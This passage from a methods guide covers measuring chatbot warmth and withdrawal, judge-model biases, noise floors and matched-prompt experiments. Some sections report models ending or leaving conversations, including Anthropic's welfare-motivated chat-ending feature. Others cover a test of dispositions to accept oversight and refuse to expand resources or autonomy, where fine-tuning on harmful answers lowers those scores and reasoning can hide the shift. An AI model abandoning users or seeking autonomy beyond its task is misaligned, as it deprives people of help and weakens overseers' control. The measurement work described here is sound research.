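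### Counting withdrawal

Withdrawal covers several behaviours, and a single yes-or-no label would hide which of them had changed. The codes below can be counted separately.

| Code | What to count | Unit | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The reply declines a request | Reply | Counting a warning attached to full help |
| Deflection | The reply changes the subject or answers another question | Message and reply | Counting a request for clarification |
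| Boundary-setting | The reply states a limit on what the chatbot will do or accept | Reply | Assuming that the conversation stopped there |
| Referral | The reply directs the user to outside help | Reply | Ignoring help given in the same reply |
| Fewer questions | The share of replies that ask the user something | Many replies | Counting "Anything else?" as interest |
| Shorter replies | The median number of words | Many replies | Treating a concise answer as an incomplete one |
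| Ending the chat | The chatbot closes the conversation | Conversation | Including endings that the user requested |

One reply can have several codes. The reply about the user's mother contains a referral, but it also offers comfort and asks a question, so few people would say it withdraws. Separate codes let a researcher pick out the referrals that come without any other help. Researchers' categories for companion chatbots and the value labels Anthropic has applied to Claude's conversations divide replies differently, so their totals are not directly comparable with totals from this scheme.

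A model can also leave a conversation without refusing a request, so counting only refusals misses some departures. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) had models continue real conversations from two public collections and tested three ways to leave: calling a software tool, writing a set phrase, or answering an inserted question about whether they wanted to leave. In up to 13% of the continued conversations, depending on the model and method, the model left without refusing anything.

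The choice of method had a large effect. The share of conversations that a model left ranged from 0.28% to 32%. Ensign and colleagues thought these rates were too high because the inserted question had a false-positive rate of 22%, and models left up to four times as often when another model had written the earlier replies. After allowing for both, they estimated real rates of 0.06% to 7%. They counted each conversation once instead of counting every message where the model tried to leave, because in a real product the chat would have ended at the first attempt.

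### Chats that Claude ends

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that these two models could end conversations in the company's consumer chat products. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether models have a welfare that matters morally, and developed the feature mainly as a precaution in case they do. In earlier tests, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it had the option, mostly after users persisted with harmful requests or abuse.

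The instructions allow Claude to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks. They prohibit this if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After a chat ends, the user can't send more messages in it but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message to create a new branch.

Claude ends a chat by calling a tool, which the operator can log, so nobody has to judge whether a sentence sounds like a goodbye. Endings that users requested belong in a separate category. A rate of zero among people in crisis would show that Claude was following its instructions, but it might still be giving them curt replies or only a helpline number.

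The log also needs to record what caused each conversation to end. Ensign and colleagues note that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could end a conversation because an automatic classifier intervened or because its hidden instructions were to stop during a confrontation. A change to the classifier would therefore have changed the number of endings even if the model stayed the same.

### What sways a judge model

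Most evidence about judge models comes from studies where they choose the best of several answers. A judge that rates warmth may have different biases, but these studies show which features can affect its scores.

Judges tend to favour answers from their own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Both ranks were for the same answer, so its quality could not explain the difference. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

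The judges did not know who had written the answers, so hiding the names does not prevent the gap. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for a subset of questions, the gap shrank slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Earlier models varied more. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a preference for their own answers in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in weaker Claude models, and the reverse in Llama 3 8B.

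The preference extends to related models. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of older open models, with no judge rating its own answers. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from judges in other families. One likely reason is that text from their own family was easier for judges to predict. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%, although the researchers caution that this does not prove a cause.

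The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers looks contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested answers with added filler and found that some judges preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter one and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

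These studies measured slightly different things. Ansari and colleagues included completeness in the judges' criteria, and a longer medical answer may really be more complete, so their result may not be a bias. Padding an answer with filler is a better test for length bias because it adds words without substance. Since the direction of the bias varies between judges, a researcher should run that test on the judge in use, particularly if an update has made the replies longer.

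Tone can affect a judge that is supposed to assess content. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When they rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. These models were more biased than the ordinary judge models of 2026, so the figure does not generalize to all judges. The result still shows how a change in tone could appear in the data as a change in substance.

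Repeating the scoring won't reveal such biases. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time, with a reliability above 0.95. Yet answers in one position won 62.5% of Gemini's comparisons and 69% of Qwen's, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. Showing every pair in both orders exposes this bias. Using judges from several families helps with family preference. Using the same version of the judge throughout a study keeps the effects of an update from being mistaken for a change in the chatbot.

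### Correcting for judge error

Even a judge without these biases will miss some cases and flag some replies that aren't cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly does not flag. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a calibration set, a group of replies that both people and the judge have labelled.

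Suppose that a chatbot withdraws from 10% of messages and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.99. Chu and colleagues' judge had about the same sensitivity for a related category. The judge detects 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of replies as true withdrawals and wrongly adds 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%. The observed rate is 3.9%. A standard formula recovers the true one:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

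This gives (0.039 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.30 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.029 / 0.29 = 10%.

Suppose the chatbot also withdraws from 10% of rude messages, but the judge's sensitivity for these is 0.60. The observed rate becomes 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 6.9%. Someone relying on the raw labels would conclude that the chatbot withdraws much more often from rude users than from polite ones, although it treats them alike.

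Correcting both groups with the same sensitivity increases the error. If the researcher applies the sensitivity of 0.30 to the rude messages, the formula gives 0.059 / 0.29 = 20%, twice the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against this kind of shared calibration in comparisons between models, and says that researchers who use it must justify it. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between input types and between periods before and after an update.

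False positives can create a similar illusion. Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of chats in which users sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. That difference may well be real, but a scorer could also report 25% when the true rate in relationship chats was 9%, if it mistook sympathy for sycophancy in about 18% of the non-sycophantic ones.

The main remedy is for people to label a fairly large sample from every input type the study compares. If people label 200 replies and find 20 withdrawals, of which the judge detected six, the estimated sensitivity is 0.30, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.52. In the example above, the true rate could then be anywhere between 6% and 21%, even if everything else were known exactly. Specificity matters too, because the same observed rate of 3.9% would imply a true rate of 6.8% if specificity were 0.98 instead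 of 0.99. Researchers can label extra replies from the rarer category, as long as they weight the results to match the full sample.

Hiding the user's message from the judge can remove one cause of uneven error. A judge that reads an insult first may excuse a curt reply or look harder for signs of withdrawal. Some replies still reveal part of the message, such as "I understand that you're angry." The judge can score warmth, referral and explicit refusal from the reply alone, but it has to read the user's question to tell whether a reply deflects it. The labels from each input type are still necessary, because the chatbot's withdrawals from rude users may be blunter and therefore easier to detect, and hiding the message doesn't correct for that.

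## How much replies vary when nothing has changed

Two samples of replies from the same chatbot will differ even with perfect scoring. A researcher therefore needs to know the noise floor, the gap between two samples from March alone, before attributing a difference between March and April to an update. The noise floor depends on how the operator runs the model, how the messages are worded, how many questions the researcher asks and how the replies are scored.

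### Why the same message gets different replies

Most of the variation comes from the random draw of words. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable word, so the same text should always give the same reply. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the process as one that "is, or should be, deterministic", but in practice the replies often still vary.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because each total is rounded down. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Operators process many users' messages together in batches to save computing time, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example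 in which such a difference changes the model's choice from "eggs" to "butter", after which the rest of the reply may differ too. The reply a user gets can therefore depend on how busy the service is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of processors also affect replies, and that storing numbers with more digits removes most of the effect.

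Replies to the same prompt can differ enough to change test results. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, at settings that should have given identical output. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task.

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured how much the wording varies. Nicholson sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI's service, and to Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. A separate condition replaced some words with synonyms. The table shows the number of distinct replies as a share of the runs, followed by the average word overlap between two replies (1 means they use the same words).

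| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, same wording | 24%, 0.89 | 9%, 0.97 |
| Temperature 0, reworded | 57%, 0.63 | 27%, 0.79 |
| Temperature 0.7, same wording | 99%, 0.52 | 99%, 0.47 |
| Temperature 0.7, reworded | 100%, 0.44 | 100%, 0.40 |

A share of 24% means about five distinct replies in 20 runs, or seven in 30. Even a perfectly repeatable model would score 5% in 20 runs or 3% in 30, so the share is not quite the chance that the next reply will be new, which is how Nicholson reads it. The measure also counts "I'm so sorry" and "I am so sorry" as different replies. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every reply was worded differently, but they may all have been equally warm. The study therefore gives good reason not to rely on a temperature of zero to make replies repeatable, but it gives little evidence of how much tone varies.

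### What rewording adds

Rewording the prompts at temperature zero more than doubled the number of distinct replies. Researchers call this effect of wording prompt sensitivity. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, measured it in the meaning and style of replies, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates the distance between lists. Replies to paraphrases of the same request were on average 0.42 apart for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.64 apart for the much older GPT-2 Large. These distances overstate the effect of paraphrasing because they include any difference there would be between replies to the same wording.

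Most research on prompt sensitivity concerns accuracy. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the format of prompts, such as spacing and capital letters, and accuracy varied by as much as 76 percentage points, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026).

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the scoring method causes much of this variation. Many tests compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options, or searched its reply for an answer in a fixed format, so a correct answer in other words could count as wrong. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 instruction templates. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the old scoring, with a standard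 deviation of 28 points. When a judge model compared the replies with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On mathematics problems, an automatic check that recognised equivalent expressions also gave stable results, so the remedy doesn't have to be a judge model.

Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. In the same study, people checked replies to 50 questions from each set. All 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions, and at least one template led to a different verdict on the rest.

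Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) defend the older view with newer models in *Brittlebench*. They altered multiple-choice questions without changing the correct answer. The largest loss of accuracy from typos and spacing errors averaged 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. For paraphrases, it averaged 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5. Prompt changes accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and over a quarter in the two commercial ones. But they ran each version of a question only once, so those shares include run-to-run noise, and Romanou and colleagues call them an upper bound.

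The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Paraphrasing alone changes the average accuracy of most recent models very little if the scoring recognises a correct answer. GPT-5 is an exception, so this can't be assumed for a new model. Typos, which are common in real users' messages, lower accuracy more.

Neither study measured tone, but measurements of tone can go wrong in the same way. Someone who counts refusals by searching for "I can't help with" will record a fall in withdrawal if the chatbot starts to write "That's not something I can do". A judge model avoids this mistake, but its own sensitivity to wording then needs measuring, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models the same pairs of replies with two versions of the instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same reply under both versions on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini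 on seven. This result is a reason for caution, but ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate, and one version also asked for step-by-step work.

### Separating the sources of variation

Suppose a researcher scores replies for warmth from 1 to 7. A simple model of each score is

Y = μ + Q + P + R + J

Here μ is the overall average, and the other terms are the effects of the question (Q), the paraphrase (P), the run (R) and the judge's reading (J). Statisticians call this a mixed model because μ is fixed and the other terms vary at random around zero. Each term's variance, its average squared distance from zero, measures how much that source contributes to the variation.

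Comparing pairs of scores is enough to estimate all four. Half the average squared difference between two scores equals the sum of the variances of everything that differs between them. The figures below are invented.

| Pair of scores | What differs | Half the average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, read twice by the judge | Reading | 0.10 |
| Two replies to the same wording | Run, reading | 0.40 |
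| Replies to two paraphrases of a question | Paraphrase, run, reading | 0.50 |
| Replies to two different questions | All four | 1.00 |

Subtracting each row from the next gives variances of 0.10 for readings, 0.30 for runs, 0.10 for paraphrases and 0.50 for questions. In practice, statistical software estimates all four variances at once from all the data.

These numbers tell the researcher where to spend effort. With q questions, p paraphrases of each, r runs of each paraphrase and one reading per reply, the variance of the average score is

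V = σ²(Q)/q + σ²(P)/(qp) + [σ²(R) + σ²(J)]/(qpr)

For 30 questions, six paraphrases and one run, V is 0.0194, and the standard error, which is the square root of V, is 0.14. Running everything ten times would produce ten times as many replies but lower the standard error only to 0.13. Using 60 questions with one run would lower it to 0.10.

A comparison between two periods is more precise when the researcher asks the same questions in both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam. A student who scores 60% on last year's paper may not be better than one who scores 50% on this year's, because last year's may have been easier. Giving both students the same paper rules out that explanation. In the warmth example, if the change is the same for every question, using identical wording in both periods removes Q and P from the difference and reduces its standard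 error from 0.20 to 0.07. The remaining error is mostly run noise, so repeated runs now help a great deal. In Wang's figures for a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest gap that would count as significant was 11 percentage points with one run and different problems for each model, but 2 to 4 points with the same problems and an average over many runs.

The sources of variation have no general ranking, because their relative sizes depend on what is scored. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas came back. Run-to-run noise accounted for 11% and 34%, respectively. Some prompts gave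 the model a creative persona or a worked example, so the 36% is far more than paraphrasing alone would produce. Still, the same replies can have a low noise floor on one measure and a high one on another, so a study of warmth and withdrawal needs a separate floor for each.

The judge can also add more variance than the term J suggests. Messing had three judge models rate the safety of 141 replies. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreement between judges over particular replies accounted for another 17%. Differences between repeated readings by the same judge contributed less than 0.5%.

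### Why 180 probes can count as 51

A question's content affects the replies to all of its paraphrases. If six paraphrases ask about a bereavement, all six will probably get warm replies, and the sixth will add little to the first five. Treating the six replies as independent observations makes the result look more precise than it is.

The correlation between two scores from the same group of paraphrases, ρ, is the share of the total variance that they have in common. In the warmth example that is 0.50/1.00 = 0.5. For groups of m paraphrases, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent scores by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

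Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula follows from adding up the m scores in a group. The variance of the sum is made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Each covariance is ρ times the variance of one score, so the total is m[1 + (m − 1)ρ] times that variance. If the scores were independent, it would be m times that variance.

For six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. The 180 probes then give as much information about the average as 180/3.5, or about 51, independent probes. With a correlation of 0 they would count as 180, and with a correlation of 1 as 30, one for each question. Someone who ignored the grouping would report a standard error of 0.07 instead of 0.14 for the average warmth score, and would conclude too often that warmth had changed.

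### An instrument tested on an unchanged model

Jerry Kaplan, an adjunct lecturer at Stanford University, applies these ideas to a complete test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The paper studies dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as accepting human oversight. The main test of self-interest measures whether a model declines options that would expand its resources or autonomy beyond what its task needs. This test and the test of oversight each have 30 questions, with six paraphrases per question. A third test uses 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A separate model classifies each reply, and the score is the percentage classified as "aligned". The models tested were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not.

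Kaplan began with a null test in which every version of a model answered every probe twice, so the true difference between the two samples was zero. Across 40 versions, the self-interest scores of the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for that difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. It excluded zero once for oversight and never for harmful requests.

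A test that always gave a result of zero would also pass this check, so Kaplan also induced changes of known strength. He trained copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The table shows the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
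|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

When Qwen's reasoning was off, the score fell steadily as the dose rose, but with reasoning on it hardly changed until the dose reached 90%. Readings of the model's internal state had already shifted by then. So the same trained model could look unchanged or very different depending on whether reasoning was on, a setting operators often change to save time and money.

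The smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. It was smaller for Qwen with reasoning on because Qwen then gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and scores near the end of a scale vary less. Scores this high also leave little room for improvement. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

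Rare replies are much harder to track. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. By the same arithmetic, detecting a rise in withdrawal from 12% to 22% of distressed messages would take about 220 replies in each period.

When the test found no change, Kaplan reported how large a change it could have missed. For Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers, with reasoning on, the 90% interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so any real shift was probably smaller than 3 points in either direction. With 25% harmful answers and reasoning off, the interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3. Both results count as "no detectable change", but the second is compatible with a fall of nine points.

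The classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Kaplan concludes that adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge does. This is consistent with Messing's result, because Kaplan measured how often one classifier contradicted itself, while Messing measured how much different judges disagreed. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if the same judge scores both versions, but this requires the judge to make the same errors on both. The null test can't show whether it does, because both of the test's samples come from one model.

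Kaplan's figures can't serve as a noise floor for tone, because they come from deliberately retraining two small open models and asking questions about dispositions. Nobody has shown that warmth in a large commercial chatbot varies by a similar amount. The check on the classifier also covered only 60 replies. Kaplan labelled 20 of them himself, and an AI assistant labelled all 60. His procedure can still be used for tone, including the advice to keep dimensions separate. In a preliminary run, the combined score for seven dimensions showed no clear change even though self-interest fell by about 18 points.

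### Comparing a shift with the noise floor

To test whether a chatbot has become colder, a researcher should therefore collect two samples before the suspected change and one after it, with the same wording, settings and judge each time. In the warmth example, two samples from the unchanged chatbot would differ by more than 0.13 points only about one time in 20. A fall of 0.1 after an update is therefore no evidence of a change, but a fall of 0.3 is much larger than chance would usually produce.

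If the later sample comes from another week, the two early samples should not come from the same five minutes. Kaplan found that readings of an unmodified model on different servers varied by up to about 3 points. Most of that gap disappeared when he excluded replies that took no position, so the servers may not have caused it. Still, measurements from a single session could underestimate how much replies vary when nothing has changed.

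The researcher should calculate the interval around the shift by resampling whole questions. The researcher draws 30 questions at random from the 30, allowing repeats, and keeps every paraphrase and run of each question drawn, from both periods. The researcher then calculates the shift in warmth, repeats the draw 10,000 times, as Kaplan did, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

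This matters most when a change is confined to a few subjects. Suppose average warmth falls by 0.2 entirely because of three questions about bereavement, for which warmth dropped by two points in the replies to all six paraphrases. Leaving run noise aside, the fall is more than four standard errors from zero if the 180 probes are treated as independent, but less than two if whole questions are the unit. About 4% of the resamples contain none of the three questions and show no fall, so the 95% interval reaches zero. The replies about bereavement did become colder, since a drop of two points across 18 probes is far beyond the noise. But the data do not show that the chatbot became colder in general. The researcher would need more questions about grief and other kinds of distress to find out how far the change extends.

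## Experiments that change one feature of a single message

Suppose a chatbot withdraws from angry users more often than from calm ones, by much more than random variation would explain. The anger may be the cause, but angry users may also ask about different things, such as refunds and disputes. Researchers can separate these explanations with matched prompts, which make the same request but differ in one chosen feature, such as politeness, anger, language or stated identity. They then compare the replies in pairs.

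In an experiment with people, one person usually can't receive both versions, because the first would affect their response to the second. A chatbot with its memory switched off starts each new chat without any trace of the last one, so it can receive both, and each request serves as its own control. If Yᵢ is the score of the reply to request i, the effect of anger on that request is

Dᵢ = Yᵢ(angry) − Yᵢ(calm)

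The average of Dᵢ estimates the effect of the angry wording across this set of requests. The researcher should send the versions in random order over the same hours. If all the angry versions go out in the evening, a change in the service during the day could look like an effect of anger.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as withdrawal, the result depends on the requests where the two replies differ. The figures below are invented.

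| | Angry version: withdraws | Angry version: engages |
|---|---|---|
| Calm version: withdraws | 10 | 6 |
| Calm version: engages | 20 | 164 |

The chatbot withdraws from 16 of the 200 calm messages (8%) and 30 of the 200 angry ones (15%). In 20 pairs it withdraws only from the angry message, and in 6 only from the calm one. If anger had no effect, run-to-run noise would still produce some pairs with different outcomes, but they would split about evenly. Under that assumption, McNemar's test puts the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 at about 1%. The 95% interval for the seven-point difference runs from 2 to 12 points.

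### What else changes with the wording

The main weakness of this design is that rewording a message rarely changes only one feature. The table shows eight versions of one request.

| Version | Message | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | "How do I appeal a parking fine?" | (baseline) |
| Polite | "Hello, could you please tell me how to appeal a parking fine?" | The message is longer |
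| Angry | "I'm furious. How do I appeal a parking fine?" | The user seems to think the fine is unfair |
| Insulting | "You're useless, but how do I appeal a parking fine?" | An earlier answer seems to have failed |
| Distressed | "I can't stop crying. How do I appeal a parking fine?" | The user may need support as well |
| Spanish | "¿Cómo recurro una multa de aparcamiento?" | Another country's law may apply |
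| Learner's English | "How I can appeal parking fine?" | Simpler words might help |
| Stated identity | "I left school at 14. How do I appeal a parking fine?" | The chatbot has a fact it could use to adjust its explanation |

The comparison is still causal, because the edit is the only difference between the messages. But attributing the effect to "anger" or "politeness" requires further checks, because the edit may have changed other features too.

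Researchers can check whether the versions differ in meaning by asking people who don't know the study's purpose to read them in random order and write down what each one asks for and what they would infer about the user. If a version is a translation, a second translator can translate it back into the original language to expose differences.

Rewriting a message to change only its tone can also change its content, even with careful instructions. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026), a language model rewrote 400 tasks so that the user sounded frustrated. Its instructions were to keep every number, option and constraint, and to add no insults, threats, deadlines or new facts. An automated audit still found 47 rewrites with missing information, such as a dropped answer option, and the team discarded those tasks. Three reviewers compared the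 meaning of the other 353 with the originals, and the team revised five of them. The reviewers came from the team or its contacts and knew which text was the rewrite, so their check was not blind.

If a study uses only one wording for each tone, its result may depend on a particular phrase. With five or six angry versions of a message, the researcher can see whether the effect appears in most of them. Besides averaging out paraphrase noise, this tests whether the result is general enough to be described as an effect of anger.

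A placebo edit changes the message about as much as the tone edit does, but without changing its tone. For example, the researcher might use "It's Tuesday" in place of "I'm furious". If the angry sentence raises withdrawal by seven points and the placebo raises it by three, only about four points can be attributed to the anger. Readers should also confirm that the angry version sounds angry. Otherwise, finding no effect may mean only that the edit was too weak.

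### Bardol's "emotional rebound"

Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, wrote each of 52 questions in three tones (neutral, positive and negative). Each of the 156 prompts was sent once to the March 2025 version of GPT-4, at a temperature of 0.7 and with no system prompt. GPT-4 had to answer in at most 100 words and then rate its own answer as positive, negative or neutral. Bardol corrected fewer than five ratings by hand.

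Bardol reports in his abstract that negative prompts received negative answers only about 14% of the time, neutral answers about 58%, and positive answers about 28%. He calls this an "emotional rebound", in which the model counterbalances the user's negativity. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), which proposes guidance on how chatbots should recover from errors, cites the study for the claim that chatbots over-correct when a prompt is framed negatively.

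However, those three percentages match the results for all 156 replies, of which 21 were negative, 91 neutral and 44 positive. Bardol gives the results for each tone in a transition matrix, a table of the share of each kind of reply for each kind of prompt. It describes the response policy for only three types of input. Each cell is a percentage of the 52 replies to one kind of prompt, so 38 neutral replies become 73.1%.

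| Prompt tone | Negative reply | Neutral reply | Positive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (Bardol's matrix) | 11.5% (6) | 53.8% (28) | 34.6% (18) |
| Negative (recalculated) | 26.9% (14) | 53.8% (28) | 19.2% (10) |
| Neutral | 11.5% (6) | 73.1% (38) | 15.4% (8) |
| Positive | 1.9% (1) | 48.1% (25) | 50.0% (26) |

If the totals are right, the first row must be wrong, because it would give 13 negative replies overall instead of 21. The second row, with 14 negative and 10 positive replies, reproduces all three totals and matches Bardol's statement that 14 of the 52 replies to negative prompts were negative. The second row is therefore probably correct, but other figures in the text disagree with the matrix, and only a recount of the published data could settle the matter.

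The two rows lead to opposite conclusions. In Bardol's matrix, positive replies are more than twice as common after negative prompts as after neutral ones, which looks like a rebound. In the recalculated row, negative replies more than double instead, and positive replies hardly increase. If that row is right, GPT-4 moved towards the user's position, not away from it.

The abstract's figure of 14% doesn't support a rebound either. It corresponds to about seven replies in 52, with a 95% interval from 7% to 25%. The rate of negative replies to neutral prompts, 11.5%, is well inside that interval. GPT-4 may give few negative answers to anyone. The recalculated figures are also uncertain. If the replies are treated as independent, the 15-point gap between 14 and 6 negative replies has an interval from just above zero to 30 points.

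Bardol summarises the differences between tones with the Frobenius distance. To calculate it, subtract one table from the other cell by cell, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

d = √Σ(aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ)²

The recalculated negative row differs from the neutral row by 0.154, −0.192 and 0.038. The squares of these differences add up to 0.062, so the distance is 0.25. Using Bardol's own negative row gives 0.27. The distances are similar even though one row suggests a rebound and the other suggests the opposite, because squaring removes the direction of each difference. The distance also needs to be compared with what chance alone would produce, which is typically about 0.13 for two independent samples of 52 replies whose true rates are those in the neutral row.

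Bardol reports a distance of 1.43 between positive and negative prompts on everyday topics and 0.53 on sensitive ones such as justice and drugs, and concludes that the effect of tone disappears on sensitive topics. But the Euclidean distance between two rows of reply shares can't exceed √2 (about 1.41), so the 1.43 figure must measure something else or contain an error. His table for sensitive topics also shows a strong effect, with the positive and negative rows 0.83 apart. Negative prompts received 67% negative replies and no positive ones, while positive prompts received 40% positive replies and no negative ones.

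The wording of the prompts is another problem. The neutral version of one question is "Does coffee improve concentration?" The negative version is "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?", which expresses an opinion about coffee but not much frustration. The rating instructions also asked whether the answer took an affirmative or negative position, so the study mostly measures stance. Even that measure is ambiguous, because an answer like "Yes, that's dubious" agrees with the user but rejects the claim about coffee. GPT-4 could reasonably have rated it positive or negative. If it rated some of these answers positive, the results would show a rebound that didn't happen.

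### Accuracy and cost

Two studies from Pennsylvania State University have larger samples, but they measure the accuracy and length of answers. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) tested four models on 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It added prefixes in tones from flattering to threatening, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you", and ran every condition ten times. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) used new prefixes of similar length and told the models to reason step by step. The table compares the accuracy of answers to neutral and threatening prompts.

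| Model | First study: neutral | First study: threatening | Second study: neutral | Second study: threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 88.3% | 87.0% |

All four differences in the first study were statistically significant, yet three of them changed direction in the second. The first study's tests showed that the differences were unlikely to come from random variation between runs or, for Flash Lite, between questions, but not that other threats would have the same effect. The prefixes and the instructions both changed between the studies, so it is impossible to tell which caused the reversals. The 11-point drop for GPT-5-nano is therefore evidence about the particular prompts used, not about threatening chatbots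 in general. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone switches models between modes of reasoning, but they describe those modes as speculative.

Answer length varied much more than accuracy. In the second study, accuracy varied by at most three percentage points between tones for any model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers averaged 2,195 tokens (words or word fragments) after the polite prefix and 1,222 after the neutral one, or 44% fewer. GPT-4o's averaged 291 after flattery and 223 after the rude prefix. Operators usually charge by the token, so these differences affect what a request costs.

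It is less clear that tone caused them. The rude prefix began "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and the very rude one included an instruction to answer without "useless commentary". A model that wrote less may just have been following instructions. The largest gap, on Flash Lite, could also come from the instructions, since the neutral prefix included one to answer with a single letter and the polite prefix included one to evaluate the question "carefully". Each tone had only one prefix, so the effect of tone can't be separated from that of the rest of the wording.

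A better test would use four prefixes: a polite one and a rude one that ask for brevity, and a polite one and a rude one that don't. Comparing polite with rude within each pair would show the effect of tone, and comparing the pairs would show the effect of asking for a short answer.

Kumar and Dobariya checked their prefixes with VADER, the sentiment tool. The scores fell from 0.95 for flattery to −0.77 for the threat, but the rude and very rude prefixes scored almost the same, at −0.09 and −0.10. The very rude wording included "Are you completely stupid?", so the scores barely reflected a difference that any reader would notice.

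Neither study scored the warmth of the replies, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question is no sign of withdrawal.

### Frustration in the words and in the voice

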